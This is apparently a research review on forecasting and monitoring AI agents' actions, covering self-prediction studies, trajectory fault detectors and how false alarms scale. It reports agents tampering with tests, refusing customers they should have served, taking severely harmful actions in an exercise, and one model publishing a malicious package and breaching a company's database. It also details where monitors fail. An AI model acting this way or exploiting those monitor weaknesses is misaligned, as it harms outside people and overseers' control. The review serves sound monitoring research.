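In *Jev with Foresight* (2026), by Qu, Chen and Labi, the forecaster was a participant, and it was right in three of four decisions. The study simulated two AI-driven cars among other traffic, one already on a motorway and the other joining it from a ramp. Every half second, each car chose to move left, move right, speed up, slow down or carry on as it was. Before choosing, one car's model forecast what the other would do at the same moment.

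That is far higher than the 11% to 24% for agents typing commands, but the tasks have little in common. The driving model chose among at most five actions, so random guessing would be right at least 20% of the time, while a command can take countless forms. Drivers also tend to repeat the same action. If a car carried on as before in 70% of decisions, a forecaster that always predicted this would be right 70% of the time. The forecaster also had part of the other car's plan, because the cars were assumed to share their target speeds, intended lanes and recent actions by radio. And it had trained on about 18,000 simulated episodes, half of them driven by the same kind of software as the car it was forecasting.

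A crash was also bad for both cars, so neither would gain by defying the other's forecast, whereas Bob does in matching pennies. The researchers didn't show the same scenes to a model that drove neither car, so they couldn't tell whether taking part helped or hurt prediction.

Forecasting the other car's choice did not clearly make driving safer either. With the full model, which made this forecast, cars collided in 2.4% of cases. Two other versions assumed that the other AI-driven car would carry on as it was. The one that copied the simulator to predict the rest of the traffic had collisions in 2.0% of cases, and the one that assumed all other vehicles would keep their speed and direction had them in 2.8%. Without any forecasts of what each action would lead to, cars collided in 26.0% of cases.

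## Forecasters trained on a model's record and the model's forecasts of itself

A spectator can prepare for a particular agent by practising on its past runs. Most outside models that guess an agent's next tool call to save time had little such practice, so their hit rates don't show how well a prepared spectator could do. The agent's advantage is that it can make its prediction with the same network that will choose the action. Researchers have tested how much each advantage helps, but mostly for predicting a model's answers to questions rather than its next tool call.

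### Learning to read one model's runs

In *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, Levy, Goldberg and Stickland (2026) studied reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Their forecaster reads the prompt, reasoning and answer from a single run and forecasts what would happen in other runs. In the rerun task, it forecasts how often the model would give the same answer to the same prompt. In the removal task, it forecasts how much less often the model would give that answer if one part of the prompt, such as a piece of evidence, were removed.

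The researchers determined the correct forecasts by running the target model ten times on each prompt. If seven of the ten runs ended in the same answer, each of the seven got the label (7 − 1)/(10 − 1) = 0.67, the share of the other runs that agreed with it. For the removal task, they also ran the model ten times on each shortened prompt. If an answer came up in 90% of the original runs and in 30% of the runs without a certain sentence, the label for that sentence was (0.9 − 0.3)/0.9 = 0.67. Ten runs give only rough labels. If an answer's true rate is 70%, a label based on nine other runs has a standard error of about 15 percentage points.

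The forecaster starts as a copy of the target model, plus a small network that turns the copy's internal numbers into a forecast. Training adjusts the whole copy. The prompts came from three datasets: factual claims to check against Wikipedia (FEVEROUS), logic puzzles (RuleTaker) and maths word problems (TreeCut). For comparison, two naive readers, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, read the same runs with no training on the target's habits. The table gives rank correlations, which are 1 if a forecaster puts all the cases in the right order and 0 if its order is unrelated to the right one.

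| Target model and task | Trained forecaster | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B, removal | 0.653 | 0.522 | 0.417 |
| Qwen3.5-2B, rerun | 0.740 | 0.267 | 0.224 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think, removal | 0.731 | 0.690 | 0.672 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think, rerun | 0.571 | 0.308 | 0.305 |

The trained forecaster did best in every comparison, using less than a ten-thousandth of the readers' estimated compute per forecast. Its lead was large on the rerun task, but on the removal task for OLMo its rank correlation was only 0.041 higher than Claude's (95% confidence interval 0.013 to 0.068). Rank correlations don't measure calibration, so these figures don't show whether a monitor could treat the forecasts as probabilities.

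Levy and colleagues also asked OLMo, without training it for the task, to forecast from its own runs. When addressed as a spectator, with the run in the prompt as a record to read, OLMo scored 0.167 on the removal task and −0.025 on the rerun task. It did somewhat better when addressed as the participant, with the same run shown as its own earlier turn in the conversation, scoring 0.226 and 0.159. These scores were still well below those of the two larger readers. OLMo is much smaller than they are, so its poor scores may reflect weak reading ability more than anything about self-knowledge.

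### What the practice taught

A model's written reasoning can leave out what influenced its answer. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes experiments in which models used hints planted in their prompts but acknowledged this in only a minority of their reasoning traces. A naive reader must rely on the stated reasons, while a trained forecaster can learn which features of the text correlate with unstable answers, regardless of what the words mean. Levy and colleagues investigated what their forecaster relied on by training versions of it for OLMo that lacked some of its advantages.

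| Version of the forecaster | Removal task | Rerun task |
|---|---|---|
| Full version | 0.723 | 0.568 |
| No reasoning text, only prompt and answer | 0.714 | 0.316 |
| Prompt only | 0.567 | 0.348 |
| Random starting weights | 0.534 | 0.477 |
| Copy of OLMo left unchanged, only the added network trained | 0.245 | 0.475 |

Removing the reasoning text lowered the score substantially on the rerun task but hardly at all on the removal task. Levy and colleagues write that it substantially hurts both, but the removal score fell only from 0.723 to 0.714, which could easily be chance when comparing single training runs. Repeating the prompt at the end, as the full version does, made a much bigger difference on the removal task. A language model reads from left to right, so by the time it reaches the answer, it has already passed the evidence it must judge. Without the second copy of the prompt, the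 score fell to 0.578 even with the reasoning included.

The version with random starting weights began with no knowledge of language or of OLMo, yet it scored 0.477 on the rerun task, above both frontier models, which scored about 0.31. Much of the trained forecaster's lead on this task must therefore come from the labelled examples. Some of what it learned from them may be crude. The scores pool all three datasets, so a forecaster can score higher just by learning that answers to one kind of question recur more often than answers to another.

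The results differed by dataset. On the logic puzzles, the trained forecaster scored 0.627 on the rerun task, against 0.069 for Claude and 0.245 for GPT-5.4. On the factual claims, Claude scored 0.607 and the trained forecaster 0.580. Every forecaster scored poorly on the maths problems, where the trained forecaster's 0.140 was the best score.

### An unfamiliar kind of task

A spectator can practice only on the situations that came up, and the forecaster's results show how much this can matter. Levy and colleagues trained it on two of the datasets and tested it on the third, first with no further training and then after at most about 600 training steps on the third dataset. The next table compares the results with the naive readers' scores on the same datasets.

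| Task and new dataset | Forecaster, no training on it | Forecaster, after brief training | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal, factual claims | 0.368 | 0.641 | 0.574 | 0.621 |
| Removal, logic puzzles | 0.446 | 0.661 | 0.649 | 0.601 |
| Removal, maths problems | 0.650 | 0.846 | 0.775 | 0.804 |
| Rerun, factual claims | 0.242 | 0.539 | 0.607 | 0.537 |
| Rerun, logic puzzles | 0.005 | 0.438 | 0.069 | 0.245 |
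| Rerun, maths problems | 0.118 | 0.193 | −0.043 | 0.058 |

Before training on the new dataset, the forecaster did worse than both naive readers in five of the six cases, and its rerun forecasts on the logic puzzles were no better than chance. After the brief extra training, it beat both readers in five of the six. It did better with a smaller change, when the researchers withheld only the numerical claims in FEVEROUS from training. There it beat Claude by 0.565 to 0.463 on the removal task and by 0.311 to 0.173 on the rerun task.

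This suggests monitoring an agent's routine work with a trained forecaster and switching to a strong general model when the work changes, at least until new labels are available. Those labels require an examiner, and labelling a prompt with 20 removable statements takes 210 runs of the target. The forecaster also starts from the target's own weights, which someone monitoring a closed model doesn't have. It is a spectator when it makes its forecasts, but building it took more access than a spectator has. Forecasting the next action is easier to learn from logs alone, because each log already records what the agent did next.

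### Asking a model what it would do

The agent might have information that no record contains. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internal workings, describes a "privileged access hypothesis", which holds that a model can use internal information under suitable questioning that outsiders can't reliably recover from its behaviour. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) designed the test that later studies have mostly followed. They trained one model to predict its own behaviour and a second model to predict the first model's behaviour from the same examples. If the first model's predictions are more accurate on new questions, it has presumably used information that the examples didn't contain.

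The questions were about a property of a short answer. For instance, a model might have to give the second letter of the word it would write after "Near the summits of Mount". If it would write "Fuji", the correct forecast is "u". The models had to reply without writing out any reasoning first. The researchers trained each model on 30,000 examples and tested it on six kinds of task left out of the training.

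Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, trained on Llama's behaviour, did so 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o also predicted itself better (49.4%) than Llama predicted it (36.6%), so greater general ability can't explain the self-prediction advantage. A shortage of examples can't explain it either, since GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at 35.2% after about 10,000 examples. The weaker GPT-3.5 predicted itself only 0.8 points better than another model did.

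The models also needed training before they could use whatever access they had to their own behaviour. Without it, GPT-4o got 32.6% of its self-predictions right, about what it would have scored by always naming the most common answer to each type of question.

Their forecasts also reflected how random their behaviour was. If a model asked for an animal says "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%, the right forecast for "a" as the second letter is 70%. On a task of this kind, Llama's forecasts of itself were off by 8.7 points on average after training, compared with 23.0 before. GPT-4o, trained on the same examples, was off by 21.3. The examples included only the most likely answer, so Llama must have got the other probabilities from somewhere else. Llama improved less on other properties.

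Binder and colleagues suspect that the model simulates itself. Within the single pass that produces its forecast, it may work out the word it would write and then take its second letter. This would also explain why the models did no better than guessing the most common answer when forecasting the sentiment of a film review they would write, the name of a story's main character or the length of their own response. A model can perhaps compute one word in a single pass, but not a whole review. By this reasoning, it should be easier for an agent to forecast which tool it will call than to forecast a 50-token command in full, though Binder and colleagues didn't test agents.

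### Being the model, or being like it

An outsider may also score lower simply because it was trained differently. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) points out that differences in training between two models may make one look like a better judge of itself. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a more specific version of this criticism. Models are better at predicting other models that resemble them, and every model resembles itself most. After controlling for this similarity, the critics found no further advantage from being the same model.

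*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) offers evidence on both sides. In one experiment, five models learned to describe features of Llama 3.1 8B, which are patterns in its internal numbers that appear with certain kinds of text, such as city names. A judge scored the descriptions from 0 to 100. Llama 3.1 8B scored 76.2 on its own features, ahead of Qwen3-8B at 70.3 and the much larger Llama 3.1 70B at 74.1 at best. But two closely related models, Llama 3 8B and a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained to follow instructions, scored 77.0 and 77.1. The models did better the more their internal numbers resembled those of the model they were describing.

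The self-advantage was particularly useful when examples were scarce. With 0.8% of the training data, Llama 3.1 8B reached 71% to 89% of its final scores on the different measures, while Qwen reached 24% to 66% of its final scores, which were lower than Llama's. If most of the benefit comes from close resemblance between the forecaster and the agent, a monitor could get much of it from a sister model of the agent, without querying the agent. However, these scores are for descriptions of features, and the result may not hold for forecasts of actions.

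A model's advantage in predicting itself disappeared in some tests that gave it and other forecasters the same text. In *Language Models Fail to Introspect*, as summarised in *Agentic Large Language Models*, researchers asked models whether sentences were grammatical and compared their answers with the probabilities the models gave those sentences. A model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than they matched other models'.

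*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) describes a test that uses temperature, the setting that determines how randomly a model picks its words. A model writes a sentence and judges whether its own temperature was high or low, and other models judge the same sentence. *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that models judged their own temperature no more accurately than that of other models. The test is demanding because temperature acts only after the network has computed its probabilities. The model could detect it only by recognizing that the chosen words were ones to which it had assigned low probability.

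### Forecasting the effect of a hint or an edit

Several groups have asked models how their answers would change if part of the prompt were different. The groups got conflicting results from questions that look similar.

Li and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions that ended with a hint, such as "Hint: A". The forecaster had to predict whether Qwen's answer would change without the hint, and what the new answer would be. After training, Qwen got both parts right 83.4% of the time, compared with 58.1% for Llama 3.1 8B trained on the same data about Qwen. Before training, Qwen got both parts right 8.9% of the time and predicted a change in only 8.6% of cases, although the researchers had chosen the questions so that its answer changed about half the time.

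Qwen leads partly because it can forecast what it would answer without the hint by working out its own answer to the question, while Llama has to work out another model's answer. But Qwen also did better on the simpler question of whether the answer would change, scoring 87.0 to Llama's 70.5 on a measure that gives equal weight to "changes" and "stays the same".

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with the same two models and a much wider range of behaviour. Claude Opus 4.6 looked through models' responses to real users for anything unexpected, then edited the prompts to find the cause. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a function that generates random numbers in 26 of 30 responses. Renaming the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" reduced the error to one response in 30. Forecasters had to say whether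 a given edit would change a given behaviour. The correct answer was "yes" for edits that shifted the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points and "no" for edits that shifted it by at most 15.

Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B each trained on 23,944 examples about themselves and, separately, on 23,944 examples about the other model. Neither predicted itself better than the other model predicted it.

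| Study | What the model forecasts | Predicting itself | Another model predicting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binder and colleagues | A property of its short answer | 48.5% | 31.8% |
| Binder and colleagues | Whether hints or challenges sway its answer | 74.5% | 76.5% |
| Li and colleagues | Its multiple-choice answer without a hint | 83.4% | 58.1% |
| Karvonen and colleagues | Whether an edit changes its behaviour | No advantage | No disadvantage |

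The first two rows are for Llama 3.1 70B with GPT-4o as the outsider. Karvonen and colleagues aren't sure why their result differs from that of Li and colleagues. The self-advantage may be fragile, as the result for hints and challenges suggests. Or a model may have to learn its general tendencies from the examples before it starts using inside information. It could learn them quickly when every example involves the same sort of hint, but take far longer when the behaviours are diverse.

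The length of the behaviour may also matter. In the hint test by Li and colleagues, the behaviour to forecast was the model's single most likely next token. In the wider test, the behaviours appeared somewhere in a free-form response, and the correct label depended on how often they appeared over repeated runs. Together with the failures on film reviews and stories, this fits the idea that a model has an advantage over outside forecasters only on behaviour it can compute in one pass. This is still a guess, because no study varied length while holding everything else constant.

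Training a forecaster on the target model's behaviour helped less in the wider test by Karvonen and colleagues than it had for Levy and colleagues. Karvonen and colleagues measured how often a forecaster gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen "yes" case than to a randomly chosen "no" case. Models trained to predict themselves from tens of thousands of examples of their own behaviour, including one with 397 billion parameters, scored within 0.03 of Claude Opus 4.8, which had no such training and only read the transcript.

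Showing the outsider the target's internal numbers did not help either. Opus scored 0.814 for Gemma from the transcript alone, and between 0.808 and 0.812 with any of three tools that translate internal numbers into words. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score fell with every tool, in one case from 0.793 to 0.654. The tools usually revealed both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never that one caused the other. Sobotka and colleagues had trained each of their more successful probes on the specific fact it was meant to detect.

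### Forecasts of a model that keeps changing

Developers update their models, so a spectator trained on an older version may forecast behaviour that the current version no longer shows. A model's forecasts of itself might adjust automatically if they use the same computation as its behaviour. Binder and colleagues tested this by training GPT-4o, which had already learned to predict itself, on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This changed how GPT-4o behaved on other prompts too. Where its behaviour had changed, its forecasts matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7%, although nobody had trained it to forecast the new behaviour.

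Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) studied the effect in more detail in *Introspective Coupling*. They trained Qwen3-8B to explain how a hint or other cue affected its answers, using labels from its behaviour before training. The training also changed Qwen's behaviour somewhat. On some questions, Qwen had answered A with the hint and B without it before training, but answered B both times afterwards, so the labels for those questions were out of date. When the label and the new behaviour called for different explanations, Qwen's explanation fitted the new behaviour 79% of the time for hinted questions, 82% for moral judgements of Reddit posts, and 63% for refusals, where the researchers had to judge a free-form response.

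This happened only if the researchers also trained Qwen to keep its ordinary answers close to the old ones. Without that training, its behaviour drifted further and its explanations fitted the old model better than the new one. In another experiment, the researchers regenerated the labels at every step and deliberately made some of them wrong. Qwen's explanations tracked its current behaviour when at least 70% of the labels were right, but became poor when 60% or fewer were.

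Training on another model's labels also worked to some extent. Llama 3.1 8B's labels agreed with Qwen's on only 53% of the questions. When Qwen trained entirely on Llama's labels, its explanations matched its own behaviour 69% of the time, down from 88% with its own labels, but they still matched Qwen's behaviour better than Llama's. Guo and colleagues then looked for a mechanism shared by Qwen's answers and explanations by swapping internal numbers between prompts. Swaps that changed Qwen's answer tended to change its explanation in the same direction, with a correlation of 0.89. The correlation was 0.53 in the version trained without the constraint on its ordinary answers.

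One test used nonsense questions, about which Qwen had no prior opinions. Qwen learned to answer them without any training in explaining those answers. In 90.5% of cases, it then correctly explained how a hint affected its answers. A version of Qwen that had learned to explain its answers to ordinary questions, but had never seen the nonsense ones, did no better than chance at explaining the first version's answers. The comparison shows that a forecaster without examples of a model's new behaviour can fail to predict it, but not how well an outside spectator could do with such examples.

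*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) raises a doubt about results of this kind. It reviews an experiment in which researchers trained models to make choices using randomly drawn preferences, such as how much weight to give each feature of a product. The models' reports of those weights correlated with the weights behind their choices at 0.54 and 0.50, compared with 0.10 and −0.01 for untrained models' guesses. But the training may have stored a description of the preferences along with the preferences themselves, so the model could be recalling that description rather than observing its own decision. Recall would be enough for a monitor that is needed only for accurate forecasts, but a stored description of general preferences may be of little help in forecasting a single unusual action.

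### Training agents to forecast their own actions

All these tests concern answers to single prompts. *Co-Evolving Acting and Forecasting for Language Agents* trains agents to forecast their own upcoming actions over long tasks, to improve their performance on those tasks. Reinforcement learning rewards the agent only for completing a task. An extra objective trains the same network on successful runs to list the current action and the next two. After training, the agent acts one step at a time and makes no explicit forecasts.

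The table compares agents trained with and without the extra objective. The AppWorld agents are versions of Qwen2.5-14B, and the others are versions of Qwen2.5-7B.

| Benchmark | Success without forecasting | Success with forecasting |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks in text) | 90.5% | 95.5% |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 64.5% | 77.0% |
| ScienceWorld (science tasks) | 64.5% | 72.5% |
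| AppWorld (using apps), normal tasks | 41.7% | 55.4% |
| AppWorld, challenge tasks | 18.7% | 22.5% |
| Customer service, telecom | 38.8% | 40.6% |
| Customer service, retail | 17.5% | 29.4% |
| Customer service, airline | 26.2% | 16.2% |

Looking ahead seems to account for much of the gain. On ScienceWorld, forecasting three actions raised success by 8 points, compared with 2 points for forecasting only the current action. Forecasting five worked slightly less well than three, probably because later actions depend on results the agent hasn't seen yet.

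The researchers also trained a separate forecaster on the runs of an agent that had learned from reward alone, and used its forecasts to help choose among eight candidate actions at each step. This raised the agent's success rate from 62.5% to 70.0% at an early stage of training and from 69.0% to 72.0% later. The same kind of help did not improve the agent that had trained to forecast (73.5% without it and 73.0% with it). The forecasts evidently contained information useful for acting, which that agent had already learned.

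These results measure how well the agents acted. The study doesn't report how often the agents' forecasts were right or compare them with an outsider's. *Speculate While You Reason* did measure accuracy, but its outside models weren't given training comparable to the agents'. Research on next actions still lacks the comparison Binder and colleagues made for short answers, in which the agent and an outsider learn from the same runs.

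Forecasts learned this way would also suit a monitor badly, because they come only from successful runs. The forecasting objective teaches the network

P(actions | history, success) ∝ P(actions | history) × P(success | history, actions)

Suppose a coding agent with a failing test edits the code 60% of the time and tampers with the test 40% of the time. Its run succeeds 50% of the time after an honest edit and 10% of the time after tampering. Runs that succeed after an honest edit are then 30% of all runs, and runs that succeed after tampering are 4%. A forecaster trained perfectly on only the successful runs would therefore give tampering a 12% chance, when the true figure is 40%. Including the failed runs would remove this bias, but when the researchers tried it, the agent's reward dropped to zero after the first few training steps because it was learning to imitate its own failures.

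The same selection affected the agent's behaviour in the airline tasks. In 38% of them, the correct outcome is an unchanged booking database, so an agent that refuses the customer's request gets full marks. Early in training, the agent succeeded at 52% of these no-change tasks and at 8.9% of the tasks that required a change. Most of the successful runs it learned to forecast were therefore refusals, and it began refusing customers whose requests it should have carried out.

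## Detecting abnormal trajectories and the record of deployed agents

Someone who monitors an agent mainly wants to know when to step in. A forecaster can help by flagging very unlikely actions. This requires no examples of bad behaviour, but the flagged actions may be surprising without being harmful. Detectors trained on faulty runs detect harm more directly, though their developers usually have to create the faults artificially.

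### From a forecast to an alarm

Suppose a monitor raises an alarm whenever an action's surprisal reaches 10 bits, meaning the forecaster gave it a probability of 1 in 1,024 or less. If one in 1,000 steps in ordinary runs reaches that threshold, an ordinary run of 50 steps has a 4.9% chance (1 − 0.999⁵⁰) of raising at least one false alarm. A higher threshold reduces that chance but misses more of the actions the monitor should catch.

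A fixed surprisal threshold can raise false alarms when an agent has many equally good options. If it picks one of a million equally likely search queries, every search has a surprisal of about 20 bits, though nothing unusual has happened. The monitor can subtract the expected surprisal, which here is also about 20 bits, or sort actions into broad types and ignore the wording. But broad types can hide important differences, since an order sent to a shop and a tip sent to the police may both count as "submit a form". A monitor that looks for high surprisal can also miss loops, because an agent that repeats the same steps becomes easier to predict, and its surprisal falls while it wastes time and money.

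Surprise is also a poor guide to harm. An agent whose usual search tool is down might write a short script to do the same job, which is rare but harmless. Some harmful actions are common. After several of its models broke into real systems during security tests, Anthropic built an exercise that recreated part of what had happened. In that exercise, its model Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time. For a forecaster who knew this rate, the harmful action would have a surprisal of 0.3 bits and holding back would have 2.3 bits, so the safe run would be more surprising.

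A better alarm compares two forecasts, one for ordinary runs and one for faulty runs. Suppose an ordinary agent opens a certain settings file in one step out of 10,000 and sends data to an unknown address equally rarely, so both actions have a surprisal of 13.3 bits. Suppose also that a faulty agent opens the file just as rarely but sends data to an unknown address in one step out of ten. The faulty agent's probability divided by the ordinary agent's is then 1 for opening the file and 1,000 for sending the data, so only sending the data is evidence of a fault.

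The monitor can multiply these ratios over a whole run. If the forecast for ordinary runs is exact, the chance that the product ever reaches 1,000 in an ordinary run is at most 1 in 1,000, however long the run is. But this method requires examples of how agents act when something has gone wrong.

### Detectors trained and tested on manufactured faults

Labelled examples of real faults are scarce, so researchers make their own. For *Trajectory Guard*, Advani (2026) used GPT-5 to insert one to three wrong steps into ordinary runs. In one ordinary run, an agent checks a customer's roaming charges, adds international calling, upgrades a phone and transfers a landline. In the faulty version, it also searches for new applications to download and checks for scheduled tower maintenance.

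Advani trained the detector on 5,752 ordinary runs and used faulty ones only to set its threshold and test it. The detector turns the task and the sequence of actions into two lists of numbers, and training brings these lists closer together when the actions belong to that task. It also rebuilds the sequence from its list of numbers. The rebuilding error is larger for sequences unlike those in the training data, so it serves much the same purpose as surprisal.

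The table compares it with an isolation forest, a standard outlier detector, and with language models that judged the same runs without special training. Precision is the share of flagged runs that are faulty, recall is the share of faulty runs that the detector flags, and F1 is an average of the two that is high only when both are high.

| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 | Time per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
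| Trajectory Guard | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 32 ms |
| Gemini Flash 1.5 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 603 ms |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 735 ms |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 0.77 | 0.94 | 0.85 | 557 ms |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 892 ms |
| Isolation forest | 0.43 | 0.70 | 0.53 | Under 1 ms |

Trajectory Guard was about as accurate as the better language models and at least 17 times faster. Its scores imply that it wrongly flags about 5% of ordinary runs. The isolation forest did worse than flagging every run, which would give an F1 of 0.63. It uses an average over all the steps, and one odd step among many ordinary ones barely changes that average.

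Liu, Zhang and colleagues (*TrajAD*, 2026) also tested whether a detector can find the step where a run went wrong. They collected 31,742 fault-free runs of 13 tasks in mathematics, reasoning, programming, web browsing and controlling a simulated body. A language model then made a faulty version of each run by changing one step and writing the rest to fit. About a third of the faults made the task fail, and another third wasted steps, for example by repeating actions in a loop. In the remaining third, the agent kept going even though the task was impossible or already finished. Human reviewers checked 500 samples and agreed with the labelled fault type in 96.2% of them and the labelled location in 94.5%.

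Liu and colleagues trained the small model Qwen3-4B on 90% of the runs and tested it on the rest. To locate a fault correctly, a detector had to name the right step and give a description at least loosely similar to the true one. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for faulty and ordinary runs.

| Detector | Precision | Recall | Macro-F1 | Faults located |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrajAD (trained Qwen3-4B) | 82.9% | 82.5% | 81.8% | 53.8% |
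| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 79.1% | 69.0% | 70.4% | 5.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 76.2% | 69.6% | 67.9% | 5.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B, untrained | 68.6% | 64.7% | 64.2% | 9.1% |
| Phi-3-mini, untrained | 67.8% | 28.5% | 30.7% | 3.3% |

Training improved detection a little and location a lot, though the trained detector still gets about one verdict in six wrong. A version trained without the simulated-body tasks detected faults in them almost as well as one trained with them (83.1% against 83.8%), but located fewer of the faults (38.3% against 52.5%). Detecting faults seems to transfer to new kinds of task better than locating them does.

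Liu and colleagues tested no model larger than 8 billion parameters, so their evidence doesn't support their conclusion that general-purpose models fail to locate errors whatever their size. In Advani's tests, Gemini Flash 1.5 detected faults slightly better than the specially trained detector did.

### Do manufactured faults resemble real ones?

A detector can score well on artificial faults by learning how researchers made them. Advani's faulty runs contain extra steps, so a detector could identify some of them by length alone. In the data from Liu and colleagues, a language model wrote everything after the fault, while the ordinary runs came from an existing collection. A detector might find the faulty step by noticing the change of author there. Neither study tests for this, though Advani acknowledges that relying on faults made by GPT-5 risks circularity.

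Advani also tested Trajectory Guard on two outside collections of failed runs. It flagged 86% of 3,802 runs from a security benchmark and 92% of 184 logs of failures by teams of agents. Neither collection includes ordinary runs, so a detector that flagged everything would have scored 100%. Gemini Flash 1.5 and DeepSeek did score 100% on the team logs, but we can't tell from this test whether they would also have flagged successful runs from the same source.

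Real faults may also be harder to detect because they fit the task. A search for new applications is unrelated to a request about phone contracts, whereas the models that broke into real systems were pursuing the goal they had been given. Those runs each lasted between 10 and 34 hours, and Trajectory Guard's F1 already drops from 0.96 for runs of two to five steps to 0.87 for runs of eleven or more.

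Work on a different kind of fault provides better evidence that training a detector on manufactured examples can help it with real runs.

### Actions the agent left out

An agent can finish its work unsafely without taking any wrong action. Feng and colleagues describe an agent that had to add a "remember me" option to the login of Rdiffweb, a web application for managing backups. It changed the code, passed the relevant tests and stopped. But it had not made the server reject expired sessions, so an old login cookie would keep working longer than intended.

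Scores for single actions can register this only at the last step, when the agent stops, and only if the forecaster expected the agent to add the check. A forecaster used to GLM-5.3, which omits such steps in most of its working solutions, would not be surprised when the agent stopped.

To test whether guard models notice omissions, Feng and colleagues collected 240 real runs of coding agents. Half had at least one omitted safety step, averaging 2.8, and half had none. GPT-5.6 Sol drafted the labels, and two experienced engineers reviewed and corrected them. The table shows some of the models the team tested.

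| Model | Omitted steps found | Runs with a complete, correct list | False alarms on runs with no omission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.0% | 9.2% | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 47.8% | 9.2% | 20.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 32.2% | 10.0% | 4.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 15.3% | 0.8% | 26.7% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 5.6% | 0.8% | 16.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| ObligationGuard (trained Qwen3-8B) | 57.5% | 21.7% | 10.8% |

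Qwen3Guard and Llama Guard, which are built for safety checks, did worse than most of the general models. Feng and colleagues think this is partly because the two models' training focuses on forbidden actions. Omissions were also harder to find when the need for the missing step arose early and the monitor had to remember it through later steps that didn't mention it. Five of the general models found 43% of the omitted steps on average when at most four actions followed, and 25% when more than sixteen did.

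The researchers trained their own model, ObligationGuard, on 40,000 synthetic runs. It then found more omissions in real runs than any other model did, with fewer than half as many false alarms as before its training. To make the examples, they had GPT-5.6 Sol choose a task and the steps the agent would leave out before writing the run. When GPT-5.6 Sol did all of this in one step, the trained model found 45% of the omissions instead of 57.5%. One weakness of the test is that GPT-5.6 Sol also selected the candidate runs and judged whether each answer matched the label. An omission that neither it nor the engineers noticed doesn't lower any model's score.

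The warnings had some practical value. Feng and colleagues let a coding agent work on 186 tasks and gave it the guard model's list when it first tried to stop. The agent then completed 15.1% of the tasks both correctly and safely, compared with 6.5% without the list.

### When faults are rare, most alarms are false

In the tests that included ordinary runs, about half of the runs were faulty, a share seldom seen in deployed agents. Suppose 10 of an agent's 10,000 runs are abnormal, and a detector catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest.

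| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal runs | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Ordinary runs | about 500 | about 9,490 | 9,990 |
| All runs | about 509 | about 9,491 | 10,000 |

The detector raises about 509 alarms, and only 9 of them (1.8%) are real. On a test set with equal numbers of normal and abnormal runs, 95% of the same detector's alarms would be real. Its error rates are close to those of Trajectory Guard.

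The alarms are still useful. If a person needs ten minutes to check each one, checking all 509 takes about 85 hours and finds nine of the ten abnormal runs, while 509 runs picked at random would contain about half of one on average. Reducing false alarms would help much more than catching the tenth run. For half of the alarms to be real, the detector could wrongly flag at most 0.09% of ordinary runs.

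A second detector can check the first one's alarms. If it has the same error rates and makes its mistakes independently, it passes on about 8 real alarms and 25 false ones. But two language models reading the same log are unlikely to make independent mistakes, since whatever misleads one may well mislead the other.

The rates that developers observe can be lower than in the example. According to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's report on the model Claude Mythos Preview, the company's monitoring found the model getting around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of its completions and transferring data without permission in fewer than 0.0002%. At a rate of 0.01%, about one in 560 of the example detector's alarms would be real. These figures include only what the monitoring caught, so the true rates could be higher.

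In other settings, abnormal runs are common. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, ran Claude Mythos 5 on a hacking exercise with internet access and without its usual cyber safeguards. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. On these 43 runs, the example detector would raise about ten alarms, and eight would be real. A monitor can therefore gain a lot by first identifying the settings where abnormal runs are likely.

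### How Anthropic searched its logs

Anthropic took this approach when it looked for other cases in which its models had reached real systems. An AI agent searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of security tests in which Claude might have had internet access, and Anthropic reported three incidents on 30 July 2026. In August, while gathering transcripts for an investigation by METR, an independent organisation, staff found a set that the search had missed. It contained a fourth incident, from January.

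The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million of them (1.9%) for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents again and no others as serious. The four incidents comprise seven runs, so about one in 1.3 million of the flagged transcripts was a serious case. The first pass looked for internet access because the agents couldn't have harmed anyone outside without it, and did not try to predict what they would do.

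In the incident that concerned Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The model published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database. In its written reasoning, it repeatedly claimed that all this was a simulation.

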